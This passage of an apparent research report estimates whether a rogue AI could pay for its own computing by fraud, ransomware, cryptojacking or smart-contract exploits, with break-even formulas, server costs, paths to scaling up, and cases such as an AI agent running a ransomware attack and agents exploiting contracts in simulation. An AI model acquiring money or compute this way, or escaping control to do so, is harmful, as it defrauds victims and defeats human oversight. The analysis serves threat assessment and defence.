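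That version has a different country, starting year, kind of fraud and source. The changes may be partly due to a coincidence between two figures. A Fortune (2026) article on Experian's predictions for AI fraud cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that consumers had lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud. This was also a total for all fraud, and it matches the FBI's figure for 2023.

### Counts of deepfake attempts

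Security companies often publish the growth in deepfakes that their products detect. Deloitte cites an unnamed report that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose 700 per cent in 2023, and ID Tech Wire repeats the figure. Neither source gives the number of incidents. A 700 per cent rise is an eightfold increase, which could be from 10 to 80 or from 10,000 to 80,000.

Even if the number of incidents were known, it would be hard to convert into losses. A company that checks identity documents detects more deepfakes when it gains customers or improves its software, whether or not criminals are making more. One person who tries a fake face 50 times may count as 50 attempts. The company counts the attempts it catches, but the losses come from those its software missed.

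These companies also sell protection against deepfakes, so they have a commercial reason to publicise their most alarming figure. Their counts are decent evidence that criminals are trying deepfakes on identity checks, and FinCEN's warning to banks independently supports this. But the counts are very weak evidence of how much money the criminals obtain.

### The withdrawn MIT paper

The clearest example of a bad method comes from research on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, stated that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

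The paper counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83 per cent) to "AI-enabled" groups. It lists eight such groups, led by LockBit with 815 attacks, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every attack by these groups as an AI attack. If they had left LockBit off the list, the share would have been 52 per cent.

The evidence for putting a group on the list was sometimes thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", the year after the attacks it counts. The paper also lists WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both were 2017 outbreaks that spread by ordinary programming.

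In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) stated that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers criticised it (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*) and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title (Techzine). One of the critics, Kevin Beaumont, pointed to the records of people who investigate break-ins and wrote that attackers still mostly get in through stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated (quoted in Pixel Envy, *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*).

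Counting all $7.2 billion of cryptocurrency investment losses as AI fraud would repeat Siegel and colleagues' mistake of attributing what a group did to AI because the group uses AI. The 35 per cent in the table above is therefore an estimate of how much of the money went through groups that probably had AI, and the uplift is needed to estimate how much of that money was lost because of AI.

### Evidence that would answer the question

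The cheapest improvement would be to check a sample of existing complaints. Investigators could take several hundred that mention AI and several hundred that don't, interview the victims, and examine any messages or recordings they kept. This would give rough values for $s$ and $f$. It would work best for fake videos and for victims who say what made them suspect AI. It would work worst for phone calls, which few people record, and for text, which usually has no reliable sign of whether a person or AI wrote it.

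Phones and computers seized from a scam operation would be much better evidence. They could contain the scammer's requests to a language model, its replies and the messages sent to victims, so an investigator could see whether the scammer copied, rewrote or ignored the replies. Payment records from the same operation would connect those conversations to money. But police can only seize devices from gangs they catch, which may be the least automated ones.

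Court exhibits have the advantage that defence lawyers can challenge them. A trial in the New York case might establish which software the defendants used and on which calls, which the charges don't specify. But prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendants needed AI to commit fraud, so even a conviction may not show how much AI helped them.

AI companies hold the most evidence in their logs, and have published selected cases. A company could give a more useful estimate of $a$ by reporting how many scam operations it found, how it searched for them and what they asked its AI to do. It would still need help from banks or cryptocurrency tracing firms to learn how much the operations earned.

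Researchers could even measure uplift by combining the two kinds of records. When an AI company bans a gang's accounts, or its service goes down for a day, the gang briefly loses access to that model. If tracing firms can identify the gang's wallets, they could compare its income before, during and after the interruption. A single interruption would be weak evidence, because a gang might switch to another model within the hour, and romance-baiting victims may pay weeks after the conversation that persuaded them. Data from dozens of interruptions across many gangs would come closer than any of the published totals to showing how much of the fraud would have happened without AI.

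## What a self-sustaining AI would need and what fraud yields

An AI could stay running on a small fraction of what criminals steal. At late-2026 prices, running a strong open-weight model on a rented server costs about $313,000 a year. The thieves who deceived Arup's employee took about 80 times that in a week or so. Running a thousand copies for a year, or developing a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

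### The break-even condition

For an AI that lives by fraud, Qu and colleagues' condition for self-funding becomes, over a year,

$$N \times p \times m \times k > C + cN + A$$

On the left, $N$ is the number of people the AI contacts, $p$ is the share of them who pay, $m$ is the average amount those people pay, and $k$ is the share the AI keeps after laundering and seizure. On the right, $C$ is the annual compute bill and $c$ is the cost of contacting one person. $A$ is the cost of replacing the accounts that platforms, banks and exchanges shut down.

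The number of victims is $V = Np$. If replacing accounts costs an amount $a$ per victim, then the AI breaks even when

$$V > \frac{C}{km - c/p - a}$$

The denominator is the AI's net gain per victim, which is the money it keeps minus the costs of finding one person who pays ($c/p$) and of replacing accounts. If the net gain is zero or less, no number of victims is enough.

The examples below assume that the AI keeps half of what it steals. The laundering losses worked out earlier would leave a thief with between 34 and 86 per cent, before paying any mules. The examples also assume that each contact costs five cents and that one in 1,000 people contacted pays, which puts outreach at $50 per victim. Accounts add another $50 per victim, for a total of $100. Scam compounds paid $70 to $100 for a ready-made identity, so the account figure assumes that each identity lasts for about two victims.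 Nobody has measured any of these values for an AI acting alone.

### What the computing costs

The first case is one copy of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model). At half a byte each, the parameters take up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models) has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and keep track of many conversations at once.

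Akash Network, a marketplace for cloud computing, reproduces a price index that covers 69 providers. In August 2026, the median price of an H200 was $4.47 an hour. A year of continuous use therefore costs

$$8 \times \$4.47 \times 8{,}760 \approx \$313{,}000$$

Prices vary widely around this figure. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B300 at $10.85 an hour, or about $760,000 a year for eight. The cheapest of 82 offers listed by *Cloud GPU Rental Live* on 3 December was a single AMD chip with 192 gigabytes of memory at 50 cents an hour. Eight at that price would cost $35,000 a year, but that many may not be available.

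Running a thousand copies on a thousand such servers would cost $313 million a year. An AI would need fewer servers than that to talk to a thousand people, because one server can hold many conversations at once. The dating apps that Anthropic investigated exchanged about two messages a second with 25,000 users, a load that one such server could probably handle.

Training a frontier model is harder to price. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses a database from the research group Epoch AI to put the most expensive training run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars. I use $500 million here, which would rent about 52,000 H200 chips for three months at the median price. Epoch AI bases its cost estimates on hardware wear and energy use. A renter would probably pay more for the same run, because the rent also has to cover the owner's profit.

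The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

### How many victims that means

The average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2025 was $20,700. An AI that kept half of that and spent $100 per victim on outreach and accounts would make $10,250 per victim. If the average loss were only $500, it would make $150.

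| What the AI pays for | Cost | Victims at $20,700 each | Victims at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server for a year | $313,000 | 31 | 2,100 |
| A thousand servers for a year | $313 million | 31,000 | 2.1 million |
| One final training run | $500 million | 49,000 | 3.3 million |
| A year of frontier research and development | $5 billion | 490,000 | 33 million |

The lower average is probably closer to what an AI could collect without human help. The Indonesian dating scam, which used AI heavily, appeared to have hundreds of victims a month and to take thousands of dollars a day, which suggests an average of a few hundred dollars per victim. The FBI's average is also probably too high, since people are more likely to report large losses.

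For one server, either number of victims looks achievable. If one person in 1,000 pays, finding 31 victims a year would require contacting about 85 people a day, and finding 2,100 would require contacting about 5,700 a day. A spammer could easily reach that many, although holding thousands of convincing conversations would be more work.

At $500 a victim, the AI would have to contact 2.1 billion people a year to fund a thousand servers, and 33 billion, about four times the world's population, to fund a year of frontier research. For projects this large, it would have to take much more from each victim or persuade a much larger share of the people it contacts to pay.

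### What actual frauds have brought in

The next table applies the same 50 per cent deduction to frauds on record. It leaves out the costs of outreach and accounts, which the records don't show.

| Fraud | Amount taken | Amount kept | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call to Sharon Brightwell | $15,000 | $7,500 | One server for nine days |
| The Indonesian dating scam, over a year | $730,000 | $365,000 | One server for 14 months |
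| The Arup theft | $25.6 million | $12.8 million | 41 servers for a year |
| All losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $893 million | $447 million | About 1,400 servers for a year |

The dating scam is the closest of these to a small scam cell, but its figure is very uncertain. It assumes that the scammers took $2,000 every day, the least that "thousands of dollars a day" can mean, and OpenAI couldn't verify even that. If the figure is right, the scam's income would barely have covered the cost of one large server, and it also had to pay for the human workers' food and housing.

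One theft the size of Arup's could pay to run a copy of an AI for decades, if the AI could hold on to the money that long. After deductions, even the whole AI-related total would not cover the $500 million training run. People ran at least most of the frauds behind that total, so it measures the scale of AI-related fraud and not what any AI has earned.

### Which assumption matters most

The average payment matters more than any other feature of the fraud itself. The table below varies one assumption at a time for a single server, starting from 31 victims a year.

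| Assumption | Favourable value | Victims | Unfavourable value | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | $145,100 | 5 | $500 | 2,100 |
| Annual cost of the server | $35,000 | 4 | $760,000 | 75 |
| Share of the money kept | 86% | 18 | 34% | 46 |
| Share of people who pay | 1 in 100 | 31 | 1 in 10,000 | 32 |

The favourable payment is the average loss in AI-related complaints about investment fraud. An AI that couldn't do the work of a scam compound's senior specialists might get only small payments and need hundreds of times as many victims.

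The share of people who pay hardly matters in the table because, at five cents a contact, even 10,000 failed attempts cost only $500. It matters much more when payments are small. With an average payment of $500, the AI keeps $250 and spends $50 on accounts, leaving $200 to find the next victim. If fewer than one person in 4,000 pays, finding that victim costs more than $200, so the AI loses money on every theft and running more copies would increase the loss.

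Defenders can therefore make small frauds unprofitable by raising the cost of each contact or by lowering the share of people who pay. If stricter checks on advertisers and phone numbers raised the cost of a contact from five cents to 25 cents, an AI collecting $500 at a time would break even only if at least one person in 800 paid. The same change would barely affect someone stealing $20,700 at a time.

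### How falling prices move the threshold

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimates that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from an AI falls about 13-fold a year. It compares the cheapest ways to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months.

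If the cost of running an equally capable scammer fell at the same rate, the $313,000 bill would be about $24,000 after a year. The AI would then need three victims at the FBI's average loss, or about 160 who lost $500 each. After two years the bill would be about $1,900, and the AI would need 13 victims who lost $500 each.

However, Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. At the slower rate, the bill after one year would be about $67,000, or roughly 440 victims at $500 each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

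These are estimates of the cost of answering test questions, and server rents aren't falling nearly as fast. According to Akash Network, newer GPUs could cost 10 to 20 per cent more to rent in 2027. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from smaller models that do the same work, or from software that gets more work out of each chip. A rogue AI is a particular set of files, and the release of a better small model wouldn't make it 13 times cheaper to run. It could hand the fraud over to that model, but then a different AI would be doing the work.

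A trillion-parameter model may also be more than the conversation requires. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, a model from early 2025 won people's trust over a week. If the cost of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, the cost of that model's level would have fallen about 100-fold by December 2026. A small model running on a single GPU rented at 50 cents an hour would cost $4,380 a year, less than half of what the AI would net from one victim who lost the average amount reported by the FBI. But the same model would also have to open accounts, move the money and rent its own server, and those tasks probably need a stronger agent.

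As computing gets cheaper, other costs make up more of the budget. In this example, outreach and accounts still cost $100 per victim, however little the AI pays for its server. If banks and their customers start using better AI to spot scams, the share of people who pay could also fall, even as a given level of AI capability gets cheaper.

### Why the calculation may be too generous

The examples halve reported losses because losses aren't the same as profit. Even half may be too high for large bank transfers. Banks froze 58 per cent of the money in the cases the FBI's recovery team took up, so the thefts that would pay for the most computing are also among those banks are most likely to interrupt.

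Famous cases are also the successful ones. In the New York case, I estimated that about 24 companies paid, out of at least 2,000 that the group approached. Spread over 2,000 companies, half of the alleged $129 million comes to about $32,000 for each one approached. On average, ten approaches would therefore pay for a server for a year. But if each approach has only a 1.2 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is

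$$(1 - 0.012)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

An AI would have to approach about 250 companies for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the group actually approached 10,000 companies, the AI would have to approach about 1,250. Sending that many emails is cheap, but the AI would also need bank accounts ready to receive millions of dollars at short notice.

An AI also has to pay for its server before any money comes in. Eight H200s cost about $26,000 a month, and a romance-baiting scam can take months to produce a large payment, so the AI might need three months' rent, or $78,000, or more to start. A human gang can start with a few laptops and work unpaid until the first victim pays. An AI without savings would have to start on a much cheaper machine, choose a quick fraud such as a family-emergency call, or run on a computer someone else pays for. Getting this starting money seems to me a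 bigger obstacle to surviving on one server than finding 31 victims a year.

The supply of victims is a much greater constraint on a thousand copies of the AI than on one. If each victim lost the average amount reported to the FBI, paying for a thousand servers would mean stealing about $630 million a year, or 3 per cent of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Paying for a year of frontier research would take about $10 billion, nearly half the total. Unreported fraud and victims in other countries make the real pool larger, but human scammers already target the same people, and those who have just lost everything have no money left to steal. The copies would also compete with each other. As the AI reached poorer or more suspicious people, both the average payment and the share who paid would probably fall.

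Larger scams also attract more attention. Investigators have little reason to pursue a scam that takes $600,000 a year when much larger ones are operating. A scam taking $630 million would be about five times the size of the alleged New York fraud, which led to arrests in two countries. The AI would therefore tend to keep a smaller share of the money as its income grew, so multiplying the result for one server by a thousand understates the number of victims.

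Buying so much computing could also expose the AI. It could spread a thousand servers over the 69 providers in the price index, about 15 at each, but it would have to pass identity checks at many of them. A training run normally needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Few companies can supply these, and none would be likely to rent them to an unknown customer without asking questions. Even an honest buyer with enough money might be unable to rent them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster in spring 2026 to trying to buy drugs. The shortage had apparently eased by late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess.

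### Staying running and growing into a danger

An AI that paid for one server through fraud could keep itself running, but the scenarios that worry people most involve far more computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an AI stole an amount equal to all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and laundered it at no cost, it could match that rate of spending for about six months.

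Karnofsky's scenario, with several hundred million copies, is even further out of reach. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that all AI chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Efficient open models would raise that to billions, but the AI would still need a large share of the world's AI chips.

Falling prices make it cheaper each year to maintain a fixed level of ability, but staying at the frontier gets more expensive. Poleg finds that the cost of the largest training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. According to *The Price of Progress*, even running the newest models costs 3 to 18 times more each year. An AI living on fraud could therefore survive more easily each year while falling further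 behind the models companies were building.

A self-sustaining AI might not have to match a frontier developer's spending to improve, though. Epoch AI points out that if most of that spending goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. An AI could also modify an existing open-weight model instead of training a new one.

An AI could also grow by reinvesting its profits. If every server earned twice what it cost, and the AI spent the surplus on more servers once a year, it would go from one server to a thousand in ten years, or in three years if every server earned ten times its cost. Both calculations hold only if the last server is as profitable as the first, which is unlikely because the supply of victims is limited.

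A single copy could still be dangerous without growing if it were good enough at something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. The low cost of one server matters most in that case, because the AI would need only enough income to keep running while it did the damage. The amount of harm would depend on the model's abilities, and its income from fraud would be very weak evidence of those.

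## Botnets, cryptojacking and ransomware before generative AI

An AI that could break into computers might not have to rent a server. Criminals were taking over huge numbers of other people's machines long before language models existed, using software that followed fixed instructions. If programs that simple could acquire money and computing power, doing so doesn't require human-level ability. But people wrote and maintained the programs, many of which earned very little.

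### Botnets and the yield of spam

A botnet is a group of infected computers that somebody controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can use the machines to send spam, rent them out, or charge other criminals for installing programs on them.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how much money spam sent by the Storm botnet made. Storm's worker machines sent the emails, following orders that proxy machines relayed from a few master servers, probably run by the botnet's owners. Each newly infected machine tested its connection and automatically became a worker or a proxy. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the links in some of the spam so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

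Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these altered emails advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 people reached the purchase page. The researchers counted these visits as sales, which would have brought in $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 per cent of the botnet's activity. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy spam would have earned about $3.5 million a year if Storm had sent it continuously, and Storm's owners would probably have had to give half of that to the pharmacy. The estimate is based on only 28 sales, so chance alone could put the true revenue anywhere between about $2.3 million and $5.1 million a year. The researchers warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

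The spam was probably profitable only because Storm's owners sent it themselves. Hiring someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails, so the cost of finding one buyer would have been

$$\frac{c}{p} \approx \frac{\$80}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 12{,}400{,}000 \approx \$990$$

for a sale worth about $98. Kanich and colleagues guessed that running the botnet cost roughly as much as employing "two or three good programmers". An AI that can program would be able to do that work itself.

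Storm also recruited new machines with spam that offered a fake greeting card, which was really the botnet's software. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's summary of its results, reports one infection for every 265,000 greeting-card emails, enough to add an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. The trick deceived people, but it used a ready-made message and required no conversation.

### Cryptojacking

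Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The computer's owner pays for the hardware and electricity, and the criminal gets the coins. The criminal doesn't have to persuade a victim to send money. The coins go straight to a wallet that needs no bank account, although the criminal may still have to launder them. Most cryptojackers mine Monero, a currency that ordinary computers can mine and whose transactions are hard to trace.

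Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, estimated what cryptojackers earned. They collected about 4.5 million samples of malicious software from 2007 to 2019 and extracted the wallet addresses from those that mined cryptocurrency. Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and shares the rewards, and several pools publish what they pay each wallet. The researchers used these records to trace about 741,000 Monero, worth roughly $58 million when the pools paid it out, to 2,235 campaigns between 2014 and 2019. The true total is higher, because at least one pool popular with criminals publishes no payments.

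The ten largest campaigns mined more than all the others combined, and one of them earned about $20 million in less than three years. But about 90 per cent of campaigns mined fewer than 100 Monero, worth about $7,800 at the average value in the study. That share comes from the paper's table, which lists 2,013 of 2,235 campaigns below 100 Monero, although the figure in the text is 99 per cent. At late-2026 prices, $7,800 would rent the eight-chip server from the previous section for nine days.

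Mining campaigns were cheap to start. Criminal forums sold Monero-mining programs for an average of $35, and botnet owners installed them for a fee. Only 1.7 per cent of all campaigns used such a service, compared with about 10 per cent of those that mined at least 1,000 Monero.

Keeping a campaign going was harder. Monero changes its mining calculation from time to time, and pools sometimes ban suspicious wallets. The infected computers then stop earning until the criminals update the mining program or switch wallets, which only some did. Five of the ten largest campaigns ended in April 2018, the same month Monero changed its calculation. The largest campaign continued, and used seven wallets in total.

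### WannaCry

WannaCry, released on 12 May 2017, is the best-known example of file-locking ransomware that spread by itself. It exploited a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret, until someone stole and published the agency's tool for using it. Each infected computer scanned for others with the same flaw, so WannaCry could spread without anyone opening an attachment or being deceived.

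WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries. The main outbreak lasted only a few hours because Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a web address that the program checked for before locking any files. Once the address existed, new infections did no damage.

By mid-June victims had made 327 payments, worth about $130,600. That was about one payment for every 900 infected computers, an average of 44 cents per computer. The money would have paid for one server for five months. Estimates of the damage from the outbreak run as high as $4 billion.

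WannaCry was badly designed for making money. It demanded the same ransom from every victim, $300 rising to $600. All the victims paid into the same three Bitcoin addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid. Experts also advised against paying, because nobody had reported getting their files back.

### Ransomware with people behind it

Other ransomware groups divide the work among specialists. Developers write the software and let other criminals use it for a share of the ransom. Brokers sell access to company networks they have already broken into, and someone else negotiates with the victim.

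The Record reports that brokers who sell access to networks earned about $14 million in 2025, and that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Ransom payments were nearly 60 times the brokers' earnings, so getting into a network is evidently a small part of what makes ransomware profitable.

Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives figures for the extortion cases in which the company helped victims respond between July and September 2026. Nearly 80 per cent of cases ended without payment. Among the rest, the average payment was about $1.03 million and the median was $400,000. The average across all cases, including those without payment, was roughly $205,000.

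| Operation | Scale | Income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam, 26 days in 2008 | 348 million emails | $2,732 | $8 per million emails |
| Mining malware, 2014 to 2019 | 2,235 campaigns | $58 million | $26,000 per campaign |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 300,000 computers | $130,600 | 44 cents per computer |
| Coveware's cases, July to September 2026 | Not published | Not published | $205,000 per case |

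The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because each of Coveware's cases involves a whole organisation. But even if every organisation had 10,000 computers, $205,000 would be about $20 each, more than 40 times what WannaCry collected per computer. Human negotiators explain only some of this difference, because the criminals also choose victims who can afford to pay and set the ransom accordingly.

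A gang can sometimes attack many organisations at once and still collect large sums. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P used a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer product to steal data from more than 100 organisations in 2021. Tools to exploit the flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid, which probably earned CL0P tens of millions of dollars. CL0P had to seek payment from each victim separately, and according to Coveware the method has since become less effective.

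### Total ransomware income

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid $820 million in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that this was 8 per cent less than the $892 million paid in 2024. The fall may disappear, since Chainalysis revises its totals upwards as it identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million or more. TRM Labs puts the 2025 total at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

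Ransomware payments reported by American banks to FinCEN totaled $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026).

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that gangs claimed 2,627 attacks between July and September, the most in any quarter. Multiplying that number by Coveware's average per case almost certainly gives far too high a total for the quarter, at more than $500 million. Coveware's clients seem to be richer than most victims, since Chainalysis found a median payment of only about $60,000 in 2025. Gangs also exaggerate, and many of the victims they name refused to pay.

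Recent figures suggest that attacking more organisations doesn't bring in proportionately more money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the number of victims rose by half in 2025, while the share who paid fell from 63 to 29 per cent. An AI could probably carry out many more attacks than a human gang, but it would be attacking the same organisations, which have become better at restoring their files and more willing to refuse to pay.

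Some criminals have responded by dropping the software that locks files. The Silent Ransom Group, for example, steals data and threatens to publish it. Coveware warns that several ransomware groups are studying law firms' websites, then emailing and phoning senior partners to trick them into exposing their firms' data. This form of extortion begins with the same kind of deception as an executive impersonation scam, so the evidence that AI can win trust applies to it too.

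### How low is the bar?

WannaCry took over computers faster than any human gang could have by hand, though it had no understanding of what it was doing. Mining malware turned stolen computing power into money without any conversation. Both are stronger evidence than the fraud cases that some resources are easy to acquire, because no person was directing each theft. Under the rough test given at the start, WannaCry would even have kept spreading and collecting payments if police had arrested its creators on the first morning.

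The ransomware couldn't have spent the money, however, because the payments would have stayed in three wallets until someone with the keys moved them. Similarly, mining malware kept sending coins to a wallet but couldn't use them to repair itself when Monero changed its mining algorithm. Both kinds of malware acquired resources for people and relied on people to spend them.

Running such a program also takes much less skill than making one. WannaCry spread so well because one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies had found the flaw it exploited. This objection is weaker for mining malware, which anyone could buy for the price of a meal. An AI, like the criminals, wouldn't have to invent everything it used.

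The computing power these programs took is also mostly the wrong kind for running a large AI. Mining divides easily among thousands of home computers, each working separately on a small calculation. A trillion-parameter model won't fit in a home computer's memory, and splitting it across many computers over ordinary internet connections would make it extremely slow. A botnet could run many copies of a small model, but for a large model it would be more useful as a source of income, mining cryptocurrency to rent a server that could run the model.

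### Which of the human tasks AI can now do

AI agents can write and update the software, so the work that Storm's two or three programmers did is no longer a serious obstacle. Adapting a mining program to a new calculation is a much smaller job than the weeks-long programming tasks that METR's agents have completed.

AI agents can also break into networks. In late June 2026, the security company Sysdig found an attack in which an agent explored a victim's systems, stole passwords, moved to other machines, encrypted and destroyed data, and left a ransom note. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) describes the attack as running from start to finish without a person at the keyboard, but CyberScoop says the agent didn't accomplish every step.

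The agent handled payment badly. According to ITPro, the Bitcoin address in its note appears to be one that explanatory articles often use as an example. Michael Clark of Sysdig said that either this was a coincidence or the model had produced the address because it was so common online. The agent had also locked the data with a random key that it apparently failed to keep, so a victim who paid would not have got the data back. Like WannaCry, it did a great deal of damage but had no good way to collect money. Both mistakes look easy to correct, though, so they are poor evidence of a lasting limit on what AI can do. A person could have prevented the first by putting a real address in the agent's instructions.

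Other gangs use AI for part of the work. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026), published by the security company Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a human operator and partly by an AI agent. Arete (2026), which responds to such attacks, says gangs also appear to be increasingly using AI to search stolen data for the most damaging material. This helps them work out what a particular victim would pay to protect, which WannaCry never attempted.

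It is less certain that AI can negotiate a ransom. Experiments and the fake dating apps show that AI can keep up a long conversation and win trust, but a ransom victim already knows they are dealing with a criminal. The negotiator has to judge how much the victim can afford and convince them that paying will work. Current models can probably do this, at least in ordinary cases, but nobody appears to have documented one negotiating and collecting a ransom, or cashing out the proceeds, without human help.

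Whether an AI could recover from a takedown is also untested. CryptoLocker, an early and profitable ransomware program, spread partly through an existing botnet and stopped in 2014 when police in several countries took that botnet down. An AI agent could react far faster than the people who ran CryptoLocker. An expert quoted by ITPro says an agent can correct a failed step and try again in under a minute. The agent wouldn't need anyone's permission to rewrite a program, but it would need money to replace a seized server or the funds in a frozen wallet, and after a takedown it might have none.

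## What AI agents have obtained when no criminal was directing them

In almost every theft described so far, a criminal chose the victims or collected the money. Researchers have given AI agents some money, a few tools and a goal, and recorded what they earned or stole. In two other cases, agents did things nobody had asked them to do. These cases are closer to autonomous resource acquisition than human-run fraud is, but most of the gains were tiny or simulated, and people usually supplied the bank account, wallet or computer.

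### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in 2025. It measures the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The AI would need to obtain a model's files and computing power, copy itself onto new machines and stay there. RepliBench's tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks.

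AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. The strongest models were better at obtaining compute and money than at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. These tests are some of the only evidence about the last of the five stages, conversion into compute.

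The tasks were simplified, and AISI warns that a model that passes them might still fail at the real task. A real attempt would also require the agent to succeed at several steps in a row. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, though it could often retry a failed step. AISI judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

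### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency by fixed rules. Anyone can usually read the code, and a mistake in it may let a stranger withdraw other people's money. An AI that stole this way would skip most of the stages of fraud, because it wouldn't have to win anyone's trust and the coins would go straight to a wallet.

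In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues reported how much AI agents could steal from such contracts. Their project, for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, used copies of real blockchains, so nobody lost any money. They told each agent to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it. The agent had an hour, the contract's code and balances, and a set of programming tools. It started with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, either Ether or BNB. At 2025 prices, a million BNB was worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and a million Ether was worth billions. A real thief would have to find or borrow the money an attack required.

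| Contracts | Number tested | Number exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked by real thieves, 2020 to 2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Those attacked after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recently launched, with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The $550.1 million is the least informative figure, because the models may have read about many of those attacks in training. The $4.6 million largely avoids this problem, but two contracts account for 92 per cent of it. Xiao and colleagues also found that the models' takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that trend may partly reflect when models became able to exploit those two contracts.

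The researchers had also found the vulnerable contracts in advance for the first two rows, where every contract had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. In the last row, the agents had to search for themselves. GPT-5 examined all 2,849 contracts at a cost of $3,476 and made a profit of $218, enough to pay for the eight-chip server discussed earlier for about six hours.

The profit also depended on timing. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker who had discovered it independently used it to take about $1,000. An AI that got money this way would compete with human thieves and other people's AIs.

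An AI could also report flaws for bug bounties instead of exploiting them, but it would have earned nothing that way here. The developers of one contract didn't reply to the researchers, and the researchers found no way to contact the developers of the other.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People supplied the starting money, a fridge and a checkout system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesalers, without telling the model.

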